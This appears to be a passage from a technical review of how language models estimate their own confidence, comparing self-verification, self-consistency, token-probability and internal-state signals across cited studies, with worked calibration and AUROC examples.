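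Becker and Soatto tested their method in this way with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five sets of questions, covering commonsense, common misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. The method has no parameters to fit to any of these sets. They also argue that a language model has an advantage over an ordinary classifier on unfamiliar questions, because it can write a new explanation for each one and adjust its decision accordingly.

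They acknowledge, however, that good calibration on one dataset does not guarantee good calibration on another. One reason is that the chance that an approved answer is right depends on how often the model is right to begin with. In their tests, GPT-4 answered 92 per cent of the physics questions correctly and 64 per cent of the law questions. Suppose that its judge is three times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one in both subjects. An approved physics answer would then be right 97 per cent of the time and an approved law answer 84 per cent. A developer who had tested only on physics would therefore overestimate the reliability of approved law answers.

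The judge's ability can also change with the subject. Kadavath and colleagues measured this with a score related to P(True), trained to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. They trained it on trivia and tested it on other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage, where its probabilities were also uniformly far too low. A developer could not have predicted from the trivia results which of the new tasks would go well. Adding the other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on last-word guessing to 0.85.

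The same limit applies to learned falsehoods, since a test set may contain hardly any, or different ones from those users will meet. The answer key can also contain the same mistake as the model. Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what people say. If the people who wrote the key believed the falsehood about sea air, the test would count the model's false answer as correct and its confidence as well placed.

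### A falsehood has to fit with other beliefs

The last argument is that a model that has learned a falsehood may also have learned facts that conflict with it, such as that lemon juice cures scurvy. Asking for reasons could make these facts influence the model's answer. This evidence comes from inside the model, but from parts of its training that the falsehood didn't affect.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure based on this idea and named after Socrates' method of questioning people until their contradictions emerge. The procedure starts with a statement that may be true or false.

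1. The model writes several reasons why the statement is true and several why it is false, whichever it favours.
2. For each reason, the model has to say whether the reason is true and whether its negation is true. The reason passes if the two replies are opposite. GPT-3 failed this test on simple material: it answered "true" both to the claim that one comes before zero and to the claim that one comes after it.
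3. If a reason fails, the model writes reasons for and against *that reason*, and the test is repeated one level down. Branches that never reach a passing statement are discarded.
4. A program called a MAX-SAT solver then labels every remaining statement true or false, including the original one. It picks the labels that respect as much as possible of what the model believes and of the logical links between the statements.

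The strength of the model's belief in a reason E is

w = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)]

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for the reason and 0.3 for its negation, w is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. If it gives 0.9 to both, w is zero. A model that answers "true" to everything therefore contributes nothing. This improves on asking only once whether an explanation is correct.

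Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-3 with three sets of true-or-false questions. Two sets cover common sense, and the third, CREAK, combines common sense with facts about particular people and things.

| Question set | Direct answer | Self-consistency | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| CREAK | 60.3% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

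These large gains are good evidence for the argument. In the main experiments, a small separate model decided which statements entail or contradict each other, so this was not pure self-verification. But GPT-3 itself judged whether the statements were true, and its judgments evidently contained information that was not reflected in its direct answers.

GPT-3 was also an easy case because it contradicted itself often, even about the number one. Later models may be more consistent, and their remaining errors would then be ones that fit their other beliefs. For example, a model that has learned the false claim about sea air answers "true" to it and "false" to its negation, so the claim passes the test in step 2.

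Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, use proofs instead. Their system turns each possible answer into a statement and writes premises from which the statement should follow. It then estimates the probability that each premise is true and that the conclusion follows, and multiplies these probabilities to score the proof. Writing out the premises makes a false one easier to reject. One of their examples is a proof that rabbits have six legs, because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. If the model gives the first premise 0.99, the second 0.05 and the inference 0.95, the proof scores about 0.05.

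Entailer compares the proof's score with the model's direct confidence in the statement and keeps the higher of the two. If the model had learned that rabbits have six legs and gave this a direct confidence of 0.9, the failed proof would not lower that score. Entailer would reject the statement only if a rival answer scored higher. On two sets of science questions, requiring proofs gave about the same accuracy as answering directly. The proofs did make the answers easier to follow, and people judged that more than 70 per cent of the proofs clearly showed how the answer followed from the premises. Entailer's judge also relied on human help, because Tafjord and colleagues trained it partly on crowdworkers' verdicts on 3,673 bad proofs like the one about rabbits.

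REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), puts the model's beliefs into a single network. Each statement has a true or false label and a confidence, and the rules connecting the statements have confidences too. A solver then finds the most probable set of labels for the whole network, changing the model's labels for individual statements where necessary. The solver can therefore reject a belief because of the statements connected to it, which Entailer's scoring doesn't allow.

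A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows when this would expose a falsehood. The solver removes all contradictions by giving up the statements or rules with the lowest total confidence. The model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to the claim that sea air causes scurvy, 0.90 to the claim that lemon juice cures it, and 0.85 to the rule that if lemon juice cures scurvy, sea air isn't the cause. These three can't all be true, so the solver gives up the rule, which has the lowest confidence, and keeps the false claim about sea air.

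Suppose there is a second conflict of the same strength: people in besieged inland towns got scurvy, and if they did, sea air isn't the cause. Keeping sea air as the explanation now means giving up two rules.

| What else the model believes | Cost of keeping sea air | Cost of giving it up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conflicting fact | 0.85 | 0.95 | falsehood kept |
| Two conflicting facts | 1.70 | 0.95 | falsehood given up |
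| Two conflicting facts and one supporting belief | 1.70 | 1.80 | falsehood kept |

The supporting belief in the last row, held at 0.90, is that land air cures sailors who come ashore. It comes with a rule, held at 0.85, that if land air cures them, sea air is the cause. Giving up the belief that sea air is the cause now means giving up that rule as well.

Whether asking for reasons exposes a falsehood thus depends on how many of the model's other beliefs conflict with it and how firmly the model holds them. A wrong date of birth for a minor painter may conflict with nothing else the model has learned. A false theory learned along with supporting claims can outweigh several true facts, and the solver will then revise those facts to fit the theory.

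## Whether the score should measure belief, agreement or correctness

The objection and the defence can both be right if "uncertainty" means different things in each. In the objection, a confidence score should give the chance that an answer is right, while in parts of the defence it only has to follow what the model believes. Becker and Soatto ask for both in one sentence. They write that useful scores should let models "express their belief in the accuracy of a prediction", and the rest of the sentence is about calibration, which is measured by comparing the scores with the facts.

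### Three quantities

*Belief* is how strongly the model holds a claim. P(True) and the self-entailment score are meant to measure it by asking the model for a judgment. *Agreement* is how consistently repeated samples give the same answer, which self-consistency and semantic entropy measure. *Correctness* is the chance that the answer is right, and only an answer key or another outside check can establish it.

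Belief and agreement are easy to confuse because the model's probabilities also produce its samples, but agreement depends on the sampling temperature too. In the earlier vitamin example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, about 70 per cent of the samples name vitamin C at a temperature of 1. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so at 0.4 the share rises to 95 per cent, and at zero every sample names vitamin C. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights or whatever the model believes. These figures would also be the same if the correct remedy were vitamin D.

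### A perfect measure of belief, tried on 100 questions

Suppose someone builds a score that reports a model's belief exactly, and tries it on 100 questions.

| Kind of question | Number | Right answers | Belief score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 60 | 60 | 0.95 |
| Guessed | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Learned falsehood | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |

The model's false beliefs are as strong as its true ones, so a score that measures belief faithfully has to give both 0.95. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 600 pairs, the wrong answer scores higher in 200, and the two tie in 1,300. Counting each tie as half a win, AUROC is 1,250 / 2,100, or 0.60. Of the 80 answers that score 0.95, only 75 per cent are right. That gap of 0.20 on 80 per cent of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.16.

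Without the 20 falsehoods, the same score has an AUROC of 0.93 and a calibration error of 0.04. It measures belief perfectly in both cases. So a poor AUROC doesn't prove that a score measures belief poorly, and a good one may only mean that the test contained few learned falsehoods.

A developer with an answer key could recalibrate the score by replacing every 0.95 with 0.75. The calibration error would fall to zero, but AUROC would stay at 0.60, because the known answers and the falsehoods would still have the same score. A score that gave known answers 1, guesses 0.5 and falsehoods 0 would reach an AUROC of 0.98, but assigning those scores would require information that the belief score doesn't contain.

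Agreement does no better here. Suppose the model repeats its known answers and its falsehoods in every sample, so agreement on them is 1, and splits evenly on the guesses, so agreement on those is 0.5. AUROC is again 0.60, and the calibration error is 0.20.

The belief score is still the right measure for some purposes. A developer who wants to know what the model learned in training should want a score of 0.95 on the claim about sea air, but a reader deciding whether to trust the answer should not.

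### Becker and Soatto's argument against calibration error

Becker and Soatto print their calibration errors in red to warn readers not to rely on them. With GPT-3.5, the two versions of their method had higher average calibration errors (0.189 and 0.176) than self-consistency (0.150), and with GPT-4 all three were about the same. They argue that calibration measures assume that training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution, which nobody can verify or falsify when a new question arrives. Calibration error therefore mixes uncertainty about the answer, which they want to measure, with uncertainty about whether the new data resemble the old, which they say cannot be quantified. They also cite work showing that a model's accuracy and the choice of bins bias the measure.

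The 100 questions support part of this. Adding the falsehoods raised the calibration error from 0.04 to 0.16, even though the way each question was scored did not change. But it also lowered AUROC, the measure Becker and Soatto prefer, from 0.93 to 0.60. Both measures evaluate a score on a particular mix of questions, so both can mislead when the mix changes.

AUROC has an advantage when only the ratio of right to wrong answers changes. Suppose the wrong answers of each kind double, to 40 learned falsehoods and 20 wrong guesses, while the 70 right answers stay the same. AUROC remains 0.60, but the calibration error nearly doubles, to 0.31. If test sets differed only in this way, there would be a good case for preferring AUROC.

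Becker and Soatto's results suggest that the proportion is not the only thing that varies. With GPT-4, the main version of their method did best on TruthfulQA out of five datasets, with an AUROC of 0.95 and a calibration error of 0.08. It did worst on law questions, with an AUROC of 0.78 and a calibration error of 0.26. Figures like these also give a rough idea of how much calibration shifts between subjects, so the second kind of uncertainty can be partly measured.

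A change in the data also cannot explain why one method has a higher calibration error than another on the same questions. Measuring the error on a labelled test set requires no assumption about future data. Using the result to predict how the score will do elsewhere does require one, and a prediction from AUROC requires the same assumption. A user who sees 0.9 will expect nine answers in ten to be right, because Becker and Soatto present their formula as a posterior probability, even though they could reasonably say that they offer only a ranking of answers.

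### Why coherence cannot certify calibration

Another defence of a belief score is that a rational believer's probabilities ought to match the frequencies. A theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) seems to imply that they will.

Dawid considers a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day for the next. She remembers all past weather and is *coherent*, which means that her probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can offer her a set of bets that she considers fair and is certain to lose. Someone now picks days on which to test her. They may use any rule, as long as they decide on each day before its weather is known. After k days, let pₖ be the share of the chosen days on which it rained and πₖ her average forecast for those days. The theorem is that, with probability one,

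pₖ − πₖ → 0

as the number of chosen days grows without limit. If the rule picks the days on which she said about 30 per cent, it will rain on about 30 per cent of them.

The proof depends on her expecting her error on any given day to be zero. If she thought 30 per cent was too low, she would have announced a higher figure. She therefore believes that her errors behave like the winnings in a fair game, and that their average approaches zero over time.

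But the "probability one" in the theorem is the forecaster's own probability. She is certain that she will be calibrated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but will soon be proved wrong.

Dawid imagines a coherent forecaster who each day names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be above or below. She finds that 80 per cent of days are above it, but coherence still requires her to give the next day an even chance of being above the temperature she names. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) restates the result for machine learning: a coherent Bayesian may learn something about the sequence of events from her miscalibration, but she will never change her method of inference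 because of it.

Good and bad forecasters both expect to be calibrated, so their expectation is no evidence that they are. Dawid asked whether any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and doubted it. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. For any forecaster, one can describe a world in which the true chance of rain always differs from her forecast, for instance 80 per cent whenever she says 30.

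Two conditions of the theorem fail for language models. One is that the forecaster learns how each forecast turned out before she makes the next, whereas a model answering users' questions usually gets no such feedback. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster without this feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she regards them as independent. For example, if ten answers all depend on one theory she considers 50% likely to be true, she expects either all ten to be right or none, while calibration requires about five to be right.

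The other condition is coherence. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) reports an audit of Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. When the auditors asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The true frequencies of such labels cannot add up to more than 1, so some of the probabilities must be too high.

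Kato uses contradictions of this kind to calculate a minimum calibration error without an answer key. In tests on four predictors and two datasets, seven predictor-dataset combinations reached the final stage, with minimums from 0.029 to 0.194. The method can prove that a predictor is miscalibrated, but a minimum of zero doesn't prove that it is calibrated. A model that gives 0.95 to the claim that sea air causes scurvy and 0.05 to its denial is coherent, and Kato points out that such a test can't detect an error in a coherent belief, however large the error is.

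Incoherence doesn't measure calibration error either. Kato describes a predictor that gives A a probability of 1 whenever A is true and 0 whenever it is false, but always gives "not A" a probability of 0.5. Since "not A" is true half the time, each set of answers is perfectly calibrated on its own, yet each pair adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

Dawid thought the problem was harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users apply it tentatively, compare its predictions with what happens, and correct or discard it when they don't match. Developers can treat a language model's confidence scores the same way, but the coherence of the model's beliefs then adds no guarantee.

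### How well agreement tracks correctness

Agreement is not inherently connected to the truth either, so we can only learn by experiment how well it tracks correctness. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, using eleven models and nine datasets that covered maths problems, questions that need several facts, planning problems and family relationships. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4, took the majority answer, and computed three scores.

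Suppose 20 of the 40 samples say vitamin C, 16 say vitamin D and 4 say vitamin B12.

- The agreement score is the share of the winner, here 0.50.
- The first-second distance is the winner's share minus the runner-up's, here 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.
- The entropy score is one minus the entropy of the shares, after dividing by the largest entropy possible for that number of answers. Here it is 1 − 0.94 / 1.10, or 0.14.

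The same samples give a confidence of 0.50, 0.10 or 0.14. We can find out which is closest to the chance of being right only by comparing them with an answer key. Lyu and colleagues did this using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better.

| Model | Agreement | First-second distance | Entropy | Best P(True) | Best stated confidence |
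|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | not tested | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | not tested | 0.154 |

All three measures of agreement beat the alternatives, though they could be compared with P(True) only on Codex, OpenAI's older model for writing code. Three to five samples gave much of the benefit, which levelled off after 15 to 20. Large models were better calibrated when they wrote an explanation before each answer.

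Agreement is a useful guide to correctness on these tasks. Most of them require several steps of reasoning, where mistakes can differ between samples. But if a model repeats a learned falsehood in all 40 samples, agreement and first-second distance are both 1, and that answer adds the largest possible penalty to the Brier score. The perfect belief score has a Brier score of 0.23 on the 100 questions, and 0.18 of that comes from the 20 falsehoods.

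Assistant training made the agreement measure less accurate. For Olmo, an open model with seven billion parameters, the measure's Brier score rose from 0.202 to 0.239 after instruction training, and to 0.268 after further training on human preferences. This would fit the finding in *The Alignment Paradox* that models repeat more of their errors after post-training, but Lyu and colleagues did not test that explanation and had results for both training stages from only one model.

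### Whether there is a belief to read apart from the samples

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, question whether a score can measure a model's belief directly, as assumed so far. On one view, a model has a hidden state of belief and can report it. On the other, which they call self-sampling, the model has no such state and can give a reliable estimate only after it has written out alternatives and can summarize them.

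One study tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, on 270 questions from five collections. The model gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The study varied how much the model reasoned before answering by cutting its reasoning off at a set length or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, the study computed semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning, which together take about as much text as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning.

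| Questions | Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Maths | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Maths | Stated confidence, with reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Maths | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

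Across all the questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.88 with the longest reasoning. On the factual questions, reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right but made its confidence much more informative. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible belief about its own uncertainty.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the reasoning and predict which answer DeepSeek would choose. When it read about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its uncertainty predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They infer that almost all of the information is in the text.

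That inference is weaker than it looks. The prompt instructs DeepSeek to reason about its confidence as well as the answer, and in the printed example it writes that its confidence is high. A model that was reporting a hidden belief would write the same kind of text, and a second model could read the confidence from it. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini also instructs it to add the correct answer to its list of candidates, so GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge may have helped.

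The poor result without reasoning has other possible explanations. An AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions is low but above chance, and a model trained to reason first may report its confidence badly when its reasoning is cut off. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar failure in assistant-trained models of three to nine billion parameters. They state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right, while the spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better. The paper attributes this to a failure of readout, meaning that the model contains the information but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

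Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which examines the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They allowed no written reasoning, and the model's stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.71. They found that a representation of confidence forms at the line break just after the answer, before the model reaches the request for a rating. When they replaced the internal state at that point with the state from a question on which the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The representation also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. For this model at least, a confidence signal can be read from the internal state without any further samples.

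A model's confidence rating can reflect what it believes without being a good guide to the truth. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer and rated its confidence in it, much as a judge does in self-verification. The models later got the same questions with permission to abstain. The ratings helped predict when the models would abstain, even after allowing for token probabilities, but separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. Raising Gemma's internal confidence signal made it abstain less often, and lowering the signal made it abstain more often. One would expect a belief to influence behavior in this way whether or not it is accurate.

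An outsider who has the correct answers can also look for signals of correctness in a model's internal state. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of several open models to predict whether the next answer would be right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers were correct between 58 and 76 per cent of the time on 16 sets of questions, where guessing would give 50. But a classifier trained on one set often did little better than chance on another, and the patterns the classifiers relied on were nearly unrelated. Maths was an exception, because classifiers trained on one set of maths problems also worked on others. If these signals are typical, a model has no single internal signal of how likely it is to be right, and a developer would need labelled questions of each kind to find the signal that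 works for that kind.

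## Whether the self-check adds to simpler confidence signals

A self-check requires extra calls to the model, so a developer needs to know whether it improves on signals that require less computation. The token probability of the answer requires the least, because the model computes it anyway. A stated confidence adds a few words of output, and self-consistency requires repeated samples but no judge.

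### Stable explanations against four alternatives

In 2024, Becker and Soatto compared their score with four alternatives on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. They used 250 questions from each of their five multiple-choice sets for GPT-3.5 and, to limit the cost, 100 from each for GPT-4. The alternatives were the token probability of the answer letter, the model's stated numerical confidence, a list of the model's five best guesses with a probability for each, and self-consistency over five step-by-step samples. They tested two versions of their own score, both with the usual five explanations. One version simply asked for an explanation, and the other asked the model to think step by step.

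| Signal | Average AUROC, GPT-3.5 | Average AUROC, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| Five best guesses | 0.619 | 0.731 |
| Token probability | 0.742 | 0.797 |
| Self-consistency | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Stable explanations, plain | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| Stable explanations, step by step | 0.802 | 0.852 |

Both versions had the highest averages, but with GPT-3.5 the lead over self-consistency was only about 0.01. Neither version beat the best alternative on calibration error with either model.

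The lead with GPT-4 was larger, at 0.058, and nearly all of it came from two sets of questions. The plain version beat self-consistency by 0.14 on commonsense questions and by 0.15 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. On medicine, law and physics, the plain version and self-consistency were within 0.015 of each other. This is a little surprising, because Becker and Soatto describe their method as most useful for complex questions such as those on law. The step-by-step version led on law by 0.04 with GPT-3.5, but trailed self-consistency there by 0.055 with GPT-4. Their claim that AUROC improved on every set with GPT-4 holds only if one picks the better of the two versions for each set, and a user would have to choose before seeing the results.

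The GPT-4 figures are based on few wrong answers, and Becker and Soatto give no error bars. GPT-4 got 92 per cent of the physics questions right, which leaves eight wrong answers in a hundred. If one of those eight moved from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top, AUROC would fall by 0.125. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 gave about 15 wrong answers.

GPT-4 answered 82 per cent of the medical questions correctly overall, and every answer in the top half by confidence was correct. This looks useful in practice, but that half contained only fifty answers, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

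Self-consistency may also have been at a disadvantage because it used only five samples. The share of five samples that agrees with an answer can take only six values, so many answers tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win. Stable-explanations confidence averages probabilities, so its scores rarely tie. More samples would give self-consistency a finer scale, and Lyu and colleagues found that its accuracy as a confidence score levelled off only after 15 to 20 samples. Stable explanations takes fifteen calls for five explanations, but ten of those calls produce a single token and take less compute than a full sample, so a fair comparison would give self-consistency between five and fifteen samples.

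### What the judge's weights contribute

Stable-explanations confidence differs from self-consistency in two ways. It uses answer probabilities instead of votes, and it weights the explanations by the judge's scores. Only the weighting is a self-check, so the lead over self-consistency could come entirely from using answer probabilities.

Becker and Soatto tested the two changes separately with GPT-3.5. One version kept the votes and added the weights, and the other used the probabilities with equal weights. The table compares their AUROC with that of ordinary self-consistency.

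| Questions | Votes, equal weights | Votes, judge's weights | Probabilities, equal weights | Probabilities, judge's weights | Change in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.783 | 0.779 | −0.004 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.853 | −0.006 |
| Medicine | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.798 | +0.020 |
| Law | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.774 | 0.792 | +0.018 |
| Physics | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.832 | 0.834 | +0.002 |
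| Average | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.805 | 0.811 | +0.006 |

Replacing votes with probabilities raised the average AUROC from 0.789 to 0.805, and adding the judge's weights raised it by another 0.006. Applying the weights to votes instead lowered AUROC on four of the five sets. The first column comes from the main comparison, so it may use different samples from the second. For GPT-3.5, most of the small gain came from using answer probabilities instead of votes, and little came from the model's judgment of its explanations.

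Even the average gain of 0.006 is doubtful, because the law row may compare results from two different prompts. Its AUROC with the judge's weights, 0.792, matches the main comparison's figure for the step-by-step version, as do its calibration error and area under the risk-coverage curve. The other four rows match the plain version, which scored only 0.736 on law. If the equal-weights figure of 0.774 came from the plain prompt, the judge's weights lowered AUROC on law by 0.038, and their average effect over the five sets was slightly negative. If it came from the step-by-step prompt, the gain of 0.018 on law stands. Becker and Soatto do not say which prompt they used.

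The medicine row also has a discrepancy. It lists the full method's accuracy as 63.3 per cent, but another table in the paper lists it as 68. Both rows where the weights appear to help therefore contain an unexplained number.

The weights look better on the area under the risk-coverage curve. The paper uses the accuracy version, where higher is better, and the weights raised the area on all five sets, most in medicine, from 0.735 to 0.784. They may therefore help pick out the safest answers even where the overall ranking hardly changes, though the doubts about the medicine and law rows apply here too. The weights also raised calibration error on four of the five sets.

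The weights may help most on medicine and law, where the questions are by far the longest and so give the judge the most text to check an explanation against. But Becker and Soatto ran this breakdown only on GPT-3.5, so nobody knows how much the judge contributed with GPT-4, where the lead over self-consistency was largest. The judge may have contributed more with GPT-4, since Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models judge their own answers better.

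A change to the generator had a larger effect than the judge's weights did. When Becker and Soatto reversed the standard order and had the model choose an answer before explaining it, AUROC fell on every set, from 0.800 to 0.766 on average, and calibration error rose from 0.189 to 0.249. An explanation written after the answer tends to justify it. If the judge could reliably recognize such explanations, its weights should have made up for some of the loss.

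Reasoning itself may account for part of how well any explanation-based score does here. All the methods had to score the model's default answer, which it gave without any explanation. On physics, 57 per cent of GPT-3.5's default answers were right, but when Becker and Soatto let it switch to whichever answer had the highest stable-explanations confidence, 72 per cent were. So on many questions the explanations led the model to a better answer, and the default answer's low score reflected that change. A developer who had generated the explanations would give the user the better answer and would want to know how far to trust it, which the paper's comparison doesn't test.

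Becker and Soatto also tested another method that uses explanations, called Think Twice Before Assure. The model explains each possible answer, then states its confidence after seeing all the explanations in one prompt. In their implementation on GPT-3.5, the method's average AUROC was only 0.67, but its calibration error was lower than their own method's on four of the five sets. They note that their implementation did slightly worse than the method's inventors reported.

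### How well the judge sorts explanations

A judge could be good at telling sound explanations from unsound ones and still change the final score very little, so it is worth looking at its verdicts directly. Becker and Soatto compared them with a simpler measure, the log-likelihood of the explanation, which is high when the model finds the wording of a text easy to predict. For an explanation of t tokens it is

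LL = (1/t) · Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Dividing by t stops long explanations from scoring low merely because they are long.

Becker and Soatto had GPT-3.5 write explanations for right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, then plotted the explanations' log-likelihoods and self-entailment scores. The average log-likelihood was slightly higher for explanations of right answers, but the two groups overlapped so much that it could hardly be used to separate them. A distinct group of explanations for wrong answers had low self-entailment scores, with no such group among the explanations for right answers. Self-entailment can thus be used to reject some fluent but unsound explanations that log-likelihood would let through. It did not reject most of them, and Becker and Soatto concede that it sometimes fails.

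The test was also easier than real use. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 a candidate answer and told it to explain why that answer could be correct, so it produced explanations for wrong answers, including ones it would never have chosen. A judge that rejects those explanations might still accept one for a wrong answer the model would choose itself. The two alternative wordings of the entailment prompt failed even at this easier kind of task.

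### A true-or-false check against signals that come free

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) sets a stricter standard for self-verification by requiring it to beat the confidence signals a developer can compute from the answer probabilities in a single pass. The study tested five open models with up to eight billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions).

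Two common methods turn token probabilities into a score for an answer option. One adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The other divides that sum by the number of tokens, so that long options aren't penalized for their length. Suppose a short option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a longer one has four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The products are 0.25 and 0.13, so the short option scores higher under the first method, with a confidence of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.13), or 0.66. The per-token averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the long option scores higher under the second, with a confidence of 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or 0.55.

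Phalod used the averaged version to choose each model's answer, then computed P(True) for that answer without worked examples or a written explanation. The table shows each signal's AUROC with the study's default wording of the check.

| Model | ARC: averaged | ARC: self-check | ARC: summed | TruthfulQA: averaged | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
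| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, the self-check was a large improvement for three of the models. With a tolerated error rate of 10 per cent, Qwen-7B could answer 46 per cent of the questions using the self-check, compared with 33 per cent using the summed likelihood and 1 per cent using the averaged likelihood.

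Some of that gain may come from correcting for a poor method of choosing answers. Averaging over length chose the right option only 60 per cent of the time for Qwen-7B, and some of its errors may be options that the model would have rejected if asked, which a self-check catches easily. The comparison with the summed likelihood is also not quite like for like, because the study evaluates that method on the answers it selects. A method that selects more accurate answers starts with a lower error rate, which may explain why the summed likelihood had a better risk-coverage curve than the self-check for Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B despite its lower AUROC.

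On TruthfulQA, the self-check performed worse than the summed likelihood with every model. It clearly improved on the averaged likelihood only with Qwen-7B, and that gain was small, at 0.073 (95 per cent interval 0.020 to 0.129). A developer who accepted one error in five could let a model answer 35 per cent of the questions using the summed likelihood, but fewer than 1 per cent using the self-check.

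For two models, TinyLlama and the distilled DeepSeek, the self-check scored lower than even the averaged likelihood under both wordings that Phalod tried. TinyLlama's self-check scored 0.363, well below chance. However, these two models are weak evidence about self-verification, because both got only about 28 per cent of the science questions right, hardly more than guessing among four options would give. The DeepSeek model has also learned to reason at length before it answers, and it could not reason at all in this test.

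The wording of the check also mattered on TruthfulQA. A second version, which framed the task as auditing an answer, raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. The same change moved it by only 0.005 on the science questions.

The self-check improved ranking but worsened calibration. For Qwen-7B on the science questions, it raised AUROC by 0.33 over the averaged likelihood, but calibration error rose from 0.166 to 0.239. On TruthfulQA, calibration error rose from 0.123 to 0.351. A developer could use the self-check to decide which answers to withhold, but its score is too poorly calibrated to show to users as a percentage.

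The contrast between ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA may reflect the difference between slips and learned falsehoods. Phalod considers this explanation consistent with the results but not established, because the two sets differ in several ways at once. They cover different subjects, their question writers made up the wrong options differently, and the models were less accurate on TruthfulQA in most cases. To show that learned falsehoods cause the drop, an experiment would have to vary them while holding the other differences fixed.

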